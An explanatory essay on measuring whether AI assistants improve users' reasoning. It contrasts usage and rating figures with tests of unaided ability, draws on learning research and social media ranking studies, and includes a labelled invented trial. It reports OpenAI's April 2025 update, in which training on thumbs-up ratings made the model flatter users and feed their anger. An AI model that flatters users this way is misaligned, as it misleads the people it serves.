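# Measuring whether an AI assistant improves its users' thinking

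## What usage figures leave out

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions in ordinary language and writes text or code on request. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. People use assistants to study, work and make up their minds about things, some of them every day. It is therefore worth knowing whether regular users reason better than before, whether more of what they believe is true, and whether they can still do the things they once did without help.

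Companies that run AI assistants can see how many people opened the product today, how long a session lasts, what share of new users come back a month later and how often people press the thumbs-up button under an answer. Such a figure is an engagement proxy when someone treats it as a sign that the product benefits people. An outcome measure tracks the change that the product's makers hope to bring about in the user. For a gym, visits per month are an engagement proxy, and the weight a member can lift after a year is an outcome measure.

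### Why companies count use

Usage is easy and quick to count because every message already leaves a record on the company's servers. Web companies decide on many changes through A/B tests, which randomly assign each user to the current version of a product or a new one and compare how the two groups behave. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) draws on thousands of such tests at Microsoft, where only a third of the ideas tested improved the figure their designers meant to improve. People who guess wrong that often need an answer within days or weeks, and a test of whether users reason better after six months takes too long.

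Use also brings in money. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI played down time spent and clicks, and acknowledged that less time in the product often means it worked. But it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as evidence of usefulness, and it expects people to subscribe if ChatGPT helps them. By June 2026 OpenAI also had an advertising business, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026), and advertising generally earns more when people see it more often.

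Some usage figures are worse guides than others. At Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug in an experiment once gave users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who could not find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more advertisements because the advertisements now looked relevant beside the bad results. To work out which figures deserved trust, Kohavi and colleagues broke the monthly total into parts:

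queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session here is a stretch of searching that ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. Fewer queries per session counted as an improvement if people still finished their tasks, and so did more sessions per user, because satisfied users were expected to come back more often.

Return visits are reasonable evidence that a search engine is useful, but they are weaker evidence for a product that can do a person's thinking. Retention figures count a user who returns because the assistant explained something well last week the same as one who returns because they can no longer write the weekly report alone. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. OpenAI presented these trends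 as a picture of how AI benefits people, but counts of messages and tasks are equally consistent with growing skill and growing dependence.

Heavy users can even fare worse than others. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by the journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not show that use caused the harm, since unhappy people may simply turn to a chatbot more, but it does make a long session a poor sign that someone is flourishing.

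### When a rating becomes a target

Thumbs-up clicks seem to be better evidence than usage figures because they record the user's judgement of an answer, but they can become less reliable when a company trains its product to earn them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop measuring well once people make it a target. Harry Shum, a Bing executive, touched on the same problem when he introduced Craswell and Radlinski's *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing*. He said that nobody has a perfect measure of satisfaction, so engineers use a stand-in, and that with powerful machine-learning systems the choice of stand-in strongly shapes what users get.

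An April 2025 update to ChatGPT is an example. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and adjusting the models to produce more like the high-scoring ones. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the A/B test liked it.

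OpenAI used thumbs-up clicks to help train the model and then, along with other figures from its A/B tests, to help decide whether to release it. Its early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked good separately, combined to make the model sycophantic. It also said that user feedback is often useful, which is fair, because a thumbs-down usually does mean that something went wrong.

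### Performance and learning

Psychologists studied a similar problem long before AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments that distinguish performance from learning. Performance is what a person can do during practice or just after it, and it fluctuates. Learning is the lasting change, which shows up later as retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge or skill over weeks, months or years. Transfer means applying it to tasks that differ from the ones practised, either slightly (near transfer) or greatly (far transfer).

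People and animals can learn without improving their performance. In a classic experiment from 1930, rats explored a maze for days without finding food and made many errors. When the experimenters added food on the eleventh day, the rats' errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had found food there all along, because they had been learning the maze during the days without food.

The reverse case, in which people perform better during practice but retain less, matters more for AI assistants. Rohrer and Taylor taught people to find the volumes of four kinds of solid, giving one group the problems one shape at a time and another group the shapes in mixed order. The one-shape-at-a-time group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did better a week later. In an older experiment, closer to what an assistant does, people practised following a moving target with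 a joystick, some of them while another person physically guided their movements. The guided group did better in training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group was ahead, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched.

Steering a joystick is very different from weighing evidence or writing an argument, so results like these give a reason to test AI assistants but cannot replace the test. The guidance hypothesis offers at least a plausible mechanism, in which learners rely on feedback while they have it and never develop the control to manage without it. *Technology-mediated feedback in instrumental music practice, performance, and learning* applies this hypothesis to musicians.

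Robert Bjork calls a condition a desirable difficulty if it slows people down or causes errors during practice but makes the learning last. Examples include spreading practice over several days and trying to recall a passage instead of rereading it. According to the theory he developed with Elizabeth Bjork, practice adds least to lasting memory when the material is already easy to recall, so a little forgetting between sessions makes the next session more effective.

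Difficulty doesn't always help people learn, though. Soderstrom and Bjork note that a difficulty stops being desirable if the learner cannot overcome it. The benefits also vary with the task and the delay. *Random Practice Enhances Retention and Spatial Transfer in Force Field Adaptation* found that when people adapted their movements to an outside force, practising in random order improved retention after ten minutes but not after 24 hours. An assistant that merely withholds answers may therefore not teach its users anything.

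Learners are poor judges of how well they are learning, so thumbs-up ratings are an unreliable measure of it. When the British postal service tested ways of training workers to type postcodes, those who spread their practice over more days remembered the skill better. But they were less satisfied with the training because they felt, correctly, that they were falling behind during it. In another study, people learning to recognise painters' styles did better on a test when they saw different painters' works mixed together than when they saw one painter's works at a time. After the test, most still said that seeing one painter at a time had taught them more.

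People's ratings of their own critical thinking may not reflect changes in how well they argue when they work with AI. Zhi and Lee's *Combining Structured Tasks and Behavioral Logs for Measuring AI's Impact on Cognition* describes an experiment in which 393 people used a set of documents to write and justify a decision, with a chatbot available at different stages or not at all. The timing of access changed how well they argued but barely changed how they rated their own critical thinking.

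### Three quantities

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, gives the distinction a notation that suits AI assistants. Y is what a person immediately produces with the tool, such as an essay, a program or an answer. K0 is what that person can do unaided before a period of use, and K1 is what they can do unaided afterwards. The quantity of interest is K1 − K0. Measuring K properly requires testing people without the tool, including whether their ability lasts and carries over to new problems.

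Records of millions of conversations contain the task and a good deal of Y, but not K0 or K1. Fan claims only that existing data cannot settle whether or not AI is eroding people's skills across the population.

Y and K can diverge because Y does not depend on who did the mental work. Offloading means handing part of that work to a tool, as when a student asks for a finished proof. Scaffolding is help that leaves the main work with the user, such as a hint, a question or a comment on an attempt. A product's design encourages one or the other but doesn't determine which users do. As Fan points out, a user can click passively through hints or check a ready-made answer line by line.

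### An invented example

Suppose that 3,000 adults are taking a three-month course in judging statistical claims. The company behind two assistants, A and B, runs a randomized trial. It gives A to 1,000 people chosen at random, B to another 1,000, and no assistant to the rest, who are the control group. Everyone takes a test out of 100, without any AI, before and after the course. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so if they differ at the end by more than luck would explain, the assistant is the reason. The control group shows what would have happened without an assistant. All the numbers are made up.

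| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on a typical day | 60% | 35% | – |
| Average session | 24 minutes | 14 minutes | – |
| Still using it in the third month | 85% | 70% | – |
| Thumbs-up, as a share of ratings | 93% | 82% | – |
| Coursework score with the assistant (Y) | 88 | 76 | – |
| Unaided score before (K0) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Unaided score after (K1) | 46 | 58 | 53 |
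| Change (K1 − K0) | −4 | +8 | +3 |

The company can fill in the first four rows from its servers and the fifth by marking coursework. A looks better on all five, so any sensible manager who saw only those rows would drop B. The last row can't be worked out from the others, because A's figures could be the same if its users had gained eight points. The manager needs both test scores. Outside a trial, A might have attracted stronger students, and if they had begun at 65 and fallen to 61, K1 alone would still put A ahead of B.

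The control group gained three points from the course itself, so each assistant's effect is its users' change minus three, which gives −7 for A and +5 for B. Researchers usually convert such effects to standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread, so that they can compare tests with different scales. If the standard deviation on this test is 20 points, A's effect is −0.35 SD and B's is +0.25 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.35 SD would move a student from the middle of a class of 100 to about 36th from the bottom.

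These averages cover everyone who received an assistant, including the 30% who had stopped using B by the third month, so they are intention-to-treat effects. Counting only the people who kept using their assistant would bias the comparison, because they probably differ from those who stopped.

Someone could accept every number in the table and still choose A, because its users will have it at hand whenever they meet a statistic. So the table does not show what the company should have measured, and people give four different answers. The first is that users' own choices and ratings are enough, since adults can tell what is useful to them. The second is to measure unaided ability, which makes K1 − K0 the figure that counts and B the better product. The third is to measure the person and the tool together, because that is how people will do the work. The fourth is to measure whether people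 who use the assistant come to hold more true beliefs, with confidence that matches how often they are right.

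## The view that users' choices and ratings are enough

Someone who holds this view would be inclined to keep Assistant A, even though its users did worse on the unaided test. Those users could stop using it whenever they liked, yet 85% were still using it in the third month, and they rated its answers highly. Some may have joined the course to improve their judgement and would be dismayed by their scores, but others may have wanted a certificate and a quick way through the coursework, which A gave them.

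### Why users might be the best judges

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose over the alternatives, a method they call revealed preference. The inference is appealing for AI assistants because an assistant's value to a user depends so much on circumstances that only the user knows. A nurse who lets ChatGPT draft a letter to a landlord may not want to get better at such letters, and may use the saved half hour to sleep. A test of unaided letter-writing would record a loss that the nurse doesn't mind.

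A company that graded its users' reasoning would also have to take sides on what good thinking is. People disagree, for instance, about how far to trust experts and how much weight tradition deserves. If the company then trained its product to raise the grades, it would be pushing one standard on a very large public, whereas satisfaction ratings let each user apply their own. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* makes the milder point that no single default personality for ChatGPT can suit 500 million weekly users from every culture.

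Users can also leave a product that harms them. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) quote a Facebook employee who told colleagues in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. If that is right, a company that harms its users will lose them even if it never learns why. The argument depends on users noticing the harm, and it is weaker where friends, employers or stored work keep people from leaving.

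### Surveys and long-run return rates

Defenders of user choice can look beyond clicks by asking people what they thought of a product once they have had time to think, and by checking whether those people still use it a year later. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes how well this has worked on social media and video platforms. It draws on published and leaked documents and a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms.

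YouTube has tried both methods. In 2012 it stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and began to count how long people watched. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept coming back. YouTube also asks viewers what they thought of particular videos. People give four or five out of five to almost anything, so one of its surveys offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Only a small fraction of viewers see a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and it uses the predictions to help rank videos.

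Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys in this way, but the predictions can be poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in the answers.

Long-run return rates have a better record. Platforms usually test a change for a week or two before launching it, which can be too short to show even whether the long-run effect is positive or negative. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed without some of its usual penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month they were more active than other users and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and moved ahead of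 a comparison group.

These results support the view, because people tired of bad material and a patient company could see this in usage data alone. But clickbait disappoints people within seconds of the click, so users can easily recognise the fault.

### When impulse and judgement disagree

The main theoretical objection comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They ask whether a platform that sincerely wants to make people happy could still go wrong by inferring what they want from their behaviour. They compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

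Their mathematical model splits the user into an impulsive self and a considered self, and counts only the considered self's benefit as real. The user works through a stream of items, such as videos. After each item there is a probability q that the considered self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item triggers an impulse to take another, whatever the considered self wants. An item is worth v on average while the considered self is interested and nothing afterwards. Each item also takes up time that would have been worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, the averages are:

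session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both equations, the first term covers the items the user wants, and the second covers the further items the user consumes on impulse after losing interest.

Suppose v is 1.5 and W is 1. A wanted item then brings a net gain of 0.5, and an unwanted one brings a net loss of 1. If q is 0.8, the user wants five items on average. The table shows what happens when the platform changes its videos.

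| Videos | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More interesting (q = 0.857, p = 0) | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Harder to put down (q = 0.8, p = 0.667) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Harder still (q = 0.8, p = 0.75) | 5 | 3 | 8, if the user came | −0.5 |

Making the videos more interesting and making them harder to put down both lengthen the session from five items to seven, so a platform that sees only session length can't tell which it has done. If it keeps making them harder to put down, the user's benefit falls to zero when sessions reach 7.5 items. Beyond that point, the considered self, which decides whether to open the app, stays away, and to the company a devoted user seems to have suddenly quit.

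Engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit even when users are not acting on impulse. Some material holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos when a short one would have been enough. An assistant that spread one answer over six messages would have the same fault. However, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if none of the material is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement leaves users nearly as well off as they could be.

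Surveys and return rates address much of this objection. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves suggest asking people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths and how much time they had meant to spend, and tracking how many people come at all as well as how long they stay. But return rates alone can miss a large loss of benefit. In the example, the user whose videos became harder to stop watching has lost four-fifths of the benefit but still comes back because a little remains.

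The model also assumes that the considered self can accurately estimate what a visit is worth. That is plausible for an evening of videos, since people have had many such evenings, but less plausible for an assistant that does part of someone's thinking. Any loss of skill shows up only when the person has to work alone, which may be months later or never. Asking people for a considered opinion can correct for impulse, but it can't reveal a loss of skill they have had no chance to notice.

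### Facebook's attempts to rank by something better

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He cited research that interaction was better for people's wellbeing, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". According to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz obtained, a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied these points according to how closely the people involved were connected.

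The aim was wellbeing, but the points still measured engagement. According to the documents, Facebook also acted because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and it feared that people might eventually stop using the platform.

The change worked, judging by the company's usage figures. Time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. But publishers and political parties learned that anger drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Facebook's data scientists warned in memos that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

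Users' own opinions are harder to establish. Facebook surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. But in one experiment, described in other internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. Such experiments miss part of the effect, because if parties and publishers write angrier posts, people in the comparison group see them too.

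In April 2020 the Facebook employee Anna Stepanov presented Zuckerberg with changes meant to reduce false and divisive posts. By her account, he was open to testing one of them but would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Facebook had introduced that measure to promote wellbeing, but it had become a reason to turn down other improvements. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, said that people will exploit any system of this kind to some extent and that the company had a team working on the problem. In 2021 Facebook began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

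Facebook also surveyed users about whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a very wide reach were more likely to be rated "bad". *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that a team then trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would call bad and to show them less prominently. It worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then tried a version that demoted more posts, but each less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce how often people visited, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman said that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

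A defender of user choice could side with Facebook, because the survey asked what was good for the world, and people may enjoy gossip that they think the world would be better without. They may have opened the app less because the cleaner feed was duller. Even so, Facebook had two measures of what its users wanted, the survey and their visits, and it kept the survey's influence small enough not to reduce visits.

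A company that relies on surveys still makes a judgement about what is good, because its choice of wording decides which of its users' opinions will count. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that answers often differed greatly depending on whether a survey asked if people liked a post or if it was good for the world. Former employees have said that Facebook picked the "good for the world" wording because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

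### What people say they want

On Twitter, now called X, people's behaviour clearly differs from their stated wishes. The platform's own experiments had found that people spend more time on it when an algorithm picks tweets they are likely to engage with than when they see the latest ones. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people also say they prefer the algorithm's picks.

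In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The participants then judged the tweets in mixed order. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, they rated the algorithm's picks only 0.06 SD higher than the chronological tweets. They rated its political picks 0.18 SD lower than the chronological political tweets. The algorithm's picks also expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD) than the chronological tweets did.

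This is good evidence for replacing clicks with considered answers. The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the tweets that person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

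Milli and colleagues caution that they had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, and that a platform with more tweets might find civil ones from opponents that people would welcome. The result is still a problem for anyone who cares about reasoning, because people seem to want to avoid being contradicted even on reflection, so asking for their considered preferences would not remove that wish.

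Choices also depend on how a company presents them. When Meta let people opt in to hiding like counts on posts, 0.72% did so. When it hid like counts by default, 35% left them hidden. Meta could have cited either figure as its users' preference. Cunningham and colleagues, who take these figures from a court case, found that on most platforms only a few percent of people ever change the settings that control their feed.

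Researchers at Northwestern University (2026) compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very heavily. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. A company could therefore improve what people see with little loss of satisfaction. But a company that tracked only enjoyment would have had no reason to choose the less toxic feed.

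### Paying people to leave Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest comparison of people's choices with their wellbeing. The researchers recruited 2,743 American Facebook users in the autumn of 2018 and asked how much money each would need to deactivate their account for four weeks. Of these, 61% named less than $102. The researchers paid a random selection of that group to deactivate and left the others to carry on as usual. More than 90% of those paid complied.

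Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day for the average person, who spent more time with friends and family and also more time watching television alone. An index of wellbeing, based on measures such as happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety, rose by 0.09 SD. This effect is small, about 25–40% as large as that of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy. About 80% of those who deactivated agreed that deactivation had been good for them. Several weeks after the trial, they were still using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group.

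Yet the median user wanted $100 to give up Facebook for four weeks, and the average was $180, after the researchers weighted the sample to resemble American users in general. A month away lowered the price by 14% at most, though it should have fallen sharply if most people were hooked without knowing it. Allcott and colleagues leave open whether these prices or wellbeing surveys better capture people's interests. They note that people may care about things other than feeling good, but also that researchers can easily shift the prices people name. A defender of revealed preference can fairly reply that people who know what life without Facebook is like, and still want $100 to go without it, are getting something from it that the happiness questions miss.

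They may have been using Facebook partly for news. People who left did not make up for it with other sources, and their score on an index of news knowledge fell by 0.19 SD, about twice the size of the gain in wellbeing. The researchers found this by asking factual questions about recent events. A company that had asked only about happiness would have concluded that leaving Facebook was an improvement and missed that people knew less. The trial lasted only four weeks, and people might have found other sources of news in a longer one.

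### Project Mercury and the court cases of 2026

Meta ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury. According to a court filing that Fast Company describes, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. According to The Jakarta Post (2025), the filing also alleges that a staff researcher wrote that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. It further alleges that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

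Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the study was a pilot to test whether researchers could avoid expectation effects, in which people report feeling better after quitting only because they expected to. In his statement, which LegalReader quotes, he said Meta stopped because the pilot failed to avoid them.

The problem he describes is real, because nobody can leave Facebook without knowing it. It affects the independent trial as well, although Allcott and colleagues found no sign that people were tailoring their answers to please the researchers, and the lasting drop in use was consistent with the survey results. But Meta's reply is also a problem for anyone who wants to replace clicks with wellbeing surveys. If expectations can overwhelm the answers, a survey taken after a visible change partly measures what users have heard about such changes. And if a company can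 drop a study when it dislikes the results, outsiders won't learn much from its surveys, even when the method is sound.

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. The verdict was for $6 million, according to Herrera's *The lawyer who beat Meta in a landmark addiction trial* (2026). The judge refused to overturn it in June, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports, and Meta has appealed. In August Meta settled with 47 states for $17 billion, ending a separate trial over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

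These cases provide little evidence about adults who judge their own interests, because they concern young people and a settlement does not establish what the products did. They do weaken the idea that being able to leave a product protects users enough, because the Los Angeles jury held the companies responsible for a design that it found addictive. The settlement may also produce better evidence, since Scientific American reports that it provides for an independent auditor to check that Meta complies and a research foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing online. Meta will also hide likes by default on posts including teenagers', a setting that fewer than one person in a hundred had chosen unprompted.

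### The flattering ChatGPT update

Relying on user ratings can go wrong even faster with an AI assistant than on social media, because a company can train the assistant directly on them, as OpenAI did for the flattering update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By April 27, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version.

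OpenAI says one main training score had been holding flattery in check. It believes the update weakened that score's influence, partly because users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them. It also says its checks before release missed the problem. The results of its standard behaviour tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery, and its trial with a small number of users didn't collect the right information to reveal it.

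OpenAI's first explanation had been simpler. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's user forum, quotes it as saying that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Defenders of user choice would say something similar. A thumbs-up, often given within seconds, records a reaction to one answer more than a considered opinion, and the users who gave it weren't asking for flattery. On this reading, OpenAI chose a poor signal and gave it too much weight, and the episode doesn't show that users are unable to judge.

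The end of the episode partly supports that reply. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring over the weekend when it concluded that something was wrong. Users' reactions had helped cause the mistake, but they also helped expose it within days, compared with two years for Facebook's clickbait experiment.

But the flattery in this update was crude and hard to miss once the model was public. A model that gracefully agreed with people a little too often might earn high ratings for years. Longer surveys might not catch it either, since experiments suggest that people may like and trust flattering chatbots more. OpenAI's remedies went beyond better ratings. It said it would test for flattery before each release, invite some users to try new models early and comment on them, and hold back a model based on its testers' judgement even when the user figures looked good.

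### What surveys can detect about reasoning

Surveys work best when they ask people about a specific experience. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it is possible to reduce how often teenagers get unwanted contact from strangers, and to see this in surveys, but quite difficult to raise general wellbeing. Instagram found that hiding likes made people 2% less likely to report comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but found no effect on their overall wellbeing. Even large changes to a feed usually shift broad measures such as wellbeing or political polarisation by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months.

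To detect a difference as small as 0.05 SD, a researcher would need about 6,300 people in each group, by the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real effect. A company with hundreds of millions of users can run a trial that large, but a university usually can't. If a smaller survey finds no change, it may just have been too small to detect one.

A survey about an AI assistant could ask about specific experiences, such as whether the assistant contradicted the user this week, whether the user checked an answer before acting on it, or whether they pasted in an essay they had meant to write themselves. People can report such things reasonably well, and a company would learn more about its users' thinking from some of the answers than from a satisfaction score. Regret is worth asking about too. If many students say they let the assistant do more than they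 had intended, the assistant resembles the bowl of chips, and the company can act on that without deciding for anyone what good thinking is.

Surveys are much worse at measuring whether reasoning has improved. A longer or calmer survey would not have corrected the postal workers and art students, because impulse was not what misled them about their training. A person who has come to believe something false will normally report being well informed, and someone whose skill has faded may not find out until they need it.

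A survey can still establish what people wanted from the assistant, including whether they mind losing a skill, which a test score can't show. The nurse with the landlord's letter may not mind. A company could ask new users which tasks they want to be able to do alone and which they are happy to hand over. Later, it could ask them to predict how well they would do the first kind without help, and then test some of them. If the predictions were accurate, ratings would deserve more trust than they do now.

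## The view that the test is what people can do without the tool

By this standard, Assistant B is clearly the better product. Assistant A's users handed in the best coursework, but on this view an ability belongs to the assistant if users lose it when the assistant is taken away.

In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished effects *with* a technology, which appear while a person works in partnership with it, from effects *of* the technology, which remain when the person works without it. They saw reasons to value either. Learning scientists, who study how people acquire and keep skills, tend to care more about the effects that remain.

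People need some skill of their own to check the assistant's work. If it misreads a study but explains its reading fluently, a user who knows no statistics has little chance of noticing. They also need that skill when the assistant isn't available, as in an exam or an outage, and when they move on to harder material. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) chose fractions for two of their experiments partly because people who struggle with fractions tend to struggle with later mathematics. A pupil who lets a chatbot do the fractions may also need it for algebra.

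Fan extends the argument to whole societies. When machines took over people's work in the past, education prepared the next generation for harder work that machines couldn't do. Students can now hand much of that harder work to AI while they are still learning to do it. Fan therefore wants researchers to measure whether education still prepares students for harder work instead of assuming it does.

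### From the baseline to the delayed test

A trial of unaided ability begins with a baseline test, which everyone takes without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) sets out a full protocol for testing assistants that help people judge whether claims are true, and most of it would suit other skills. Researchers randomly assign people to groups only after the baseline test, so the assistant cannot have influenced the baseline scores.

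Liu and colleagues' first experiment shows what can go wrong without a baseline. They recruited 354 American adults online and gave them 12 fraction problems, with a chatbot beside the problems for some of them. Then they removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions at all, they excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12, but people with the chatbot could pass that check by asking it for answers. These exclusions, together with those for failing an attention check, removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

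The people who remained in the control group were therefore probably better at fractions from the start. They beat the AI group by 0.45 SD on the last three problems. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave everyone a short test first and used the results to decide whom to exclude. The gap was then 0.20 SD. They had also changed other things, so the baseline test may not explain all of the drop from 0.45 to 0.20. But a company that had seen only the first result could have badly overestimated the harm.

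After the baseline and the random assignment, people use the assistant for a while. Trattner advises matching the length and spacing of this period to the way people will use the product. The fractions experiments took about 15 minutes, so they cannot show what a year of daily use would do. If the trial is long, researchers need to record which model people used, because the company may replace it during the trial.

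Researchers who test people without the assistant have to decide which other tools to allow. Judging a claim with a search engine and judging it from memory are different abilities, and either could count as unaided. Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the results, so researchers who allow searching must find a way to switch those answers off.

An immediate test can show how much the tool was contributing. In Trattner's version, people who have practised with the assistant judge new claims, and the researchers randomly give or withhold the assistant on each one. If people judge 90% of the claims correctly with it and 70% without it, the assistant adds 20 percentage points. Trattner calls this the tool-removal cost, but warns that it is not evidence of lost skill, because the same people might have scored 70% before the trial. The immediate test also gives people practice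 that could affect their later scores, so researchers can let a randomly chosen part of each group skip it.

The delayed test measures what people retain. Trattner gives a delay of 7 to 14 days as an example, with later tests for products that people will use repeatedly at school or work. Some people won't return for the delayed test. If the weakest users of Assistant A dropped out before the last test, A's average would rise even if nobody had learned anything. Researchers should report how many people dropped out of each group, estimate the effect for everyone they assigned to a group, and check how much the result depends on their assumptions about the missing scores.

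Each test needs new questions, or people may remember the answers. The questions also need to be equally hard each time. Researchers can arrange this by rotating them, so that one person's baseline questions appear in another person's delayed test.

### Near and far transfer

New questions can differ a little or a lot from the ones people practised. The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes a student who practised remembering strings of digits until he could recall more than 70 instead of about seven. He partly relied on reading the digits as running times, so that 3591 became 3 minutes 59.1 seconds for a mile. When researchers gave him letters instead, he could recall only about seven.

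Wooldridge and Weinstein, in *What's Transfer, and Why is it so Hard to Achieve?*, describe a more successful case. Students read about the structure of bats' wings and were later asked how an aircraft modelled on a bat would differ from a fighter jet. Those who had taken a quiz on the reading answered 68% of such questions correctly, while those who had read the material twice answered 44% correctly. But the experimenters had told the students to use what they had read. In ordinary life, a person must first notice that old knowledge applies, then recall and adapt it.

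Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that a century of debate about far transfer had been inconclusive because researchers had not specified what they meant by it. They proposed nine dimensions for doing so. Three describe what people carry over: the kind of skill (such as a fixed procedure or a general principle), the kind of improvement (such as greater speed or a better approach), and the demands on memory, including whether people must recognize on their own that the skill applies. The other six describe the setting.

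Suppose the statistics students practise on written claims such as "nine in ten people who took this remedy got over their cold within two weeks". They learn to ask how many would have recovered anyway. The table shows how a test of that skill could closely resemble the practice or differ greatly from it.

| Dimension | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | A claim about a cough medicine | A claim that a policing scheme cut burglary |
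| Physical context | At the desk where they practised | In a shop |
| Time | The same afternoon | A year later |
| Purpose | Another exercise for the course | Deciding whether to spend their own money |
| Social context | Working alone | In a meeting where everyone else believes the claim |
| Modality | Reading and typing | Hearing the claim on the radio |

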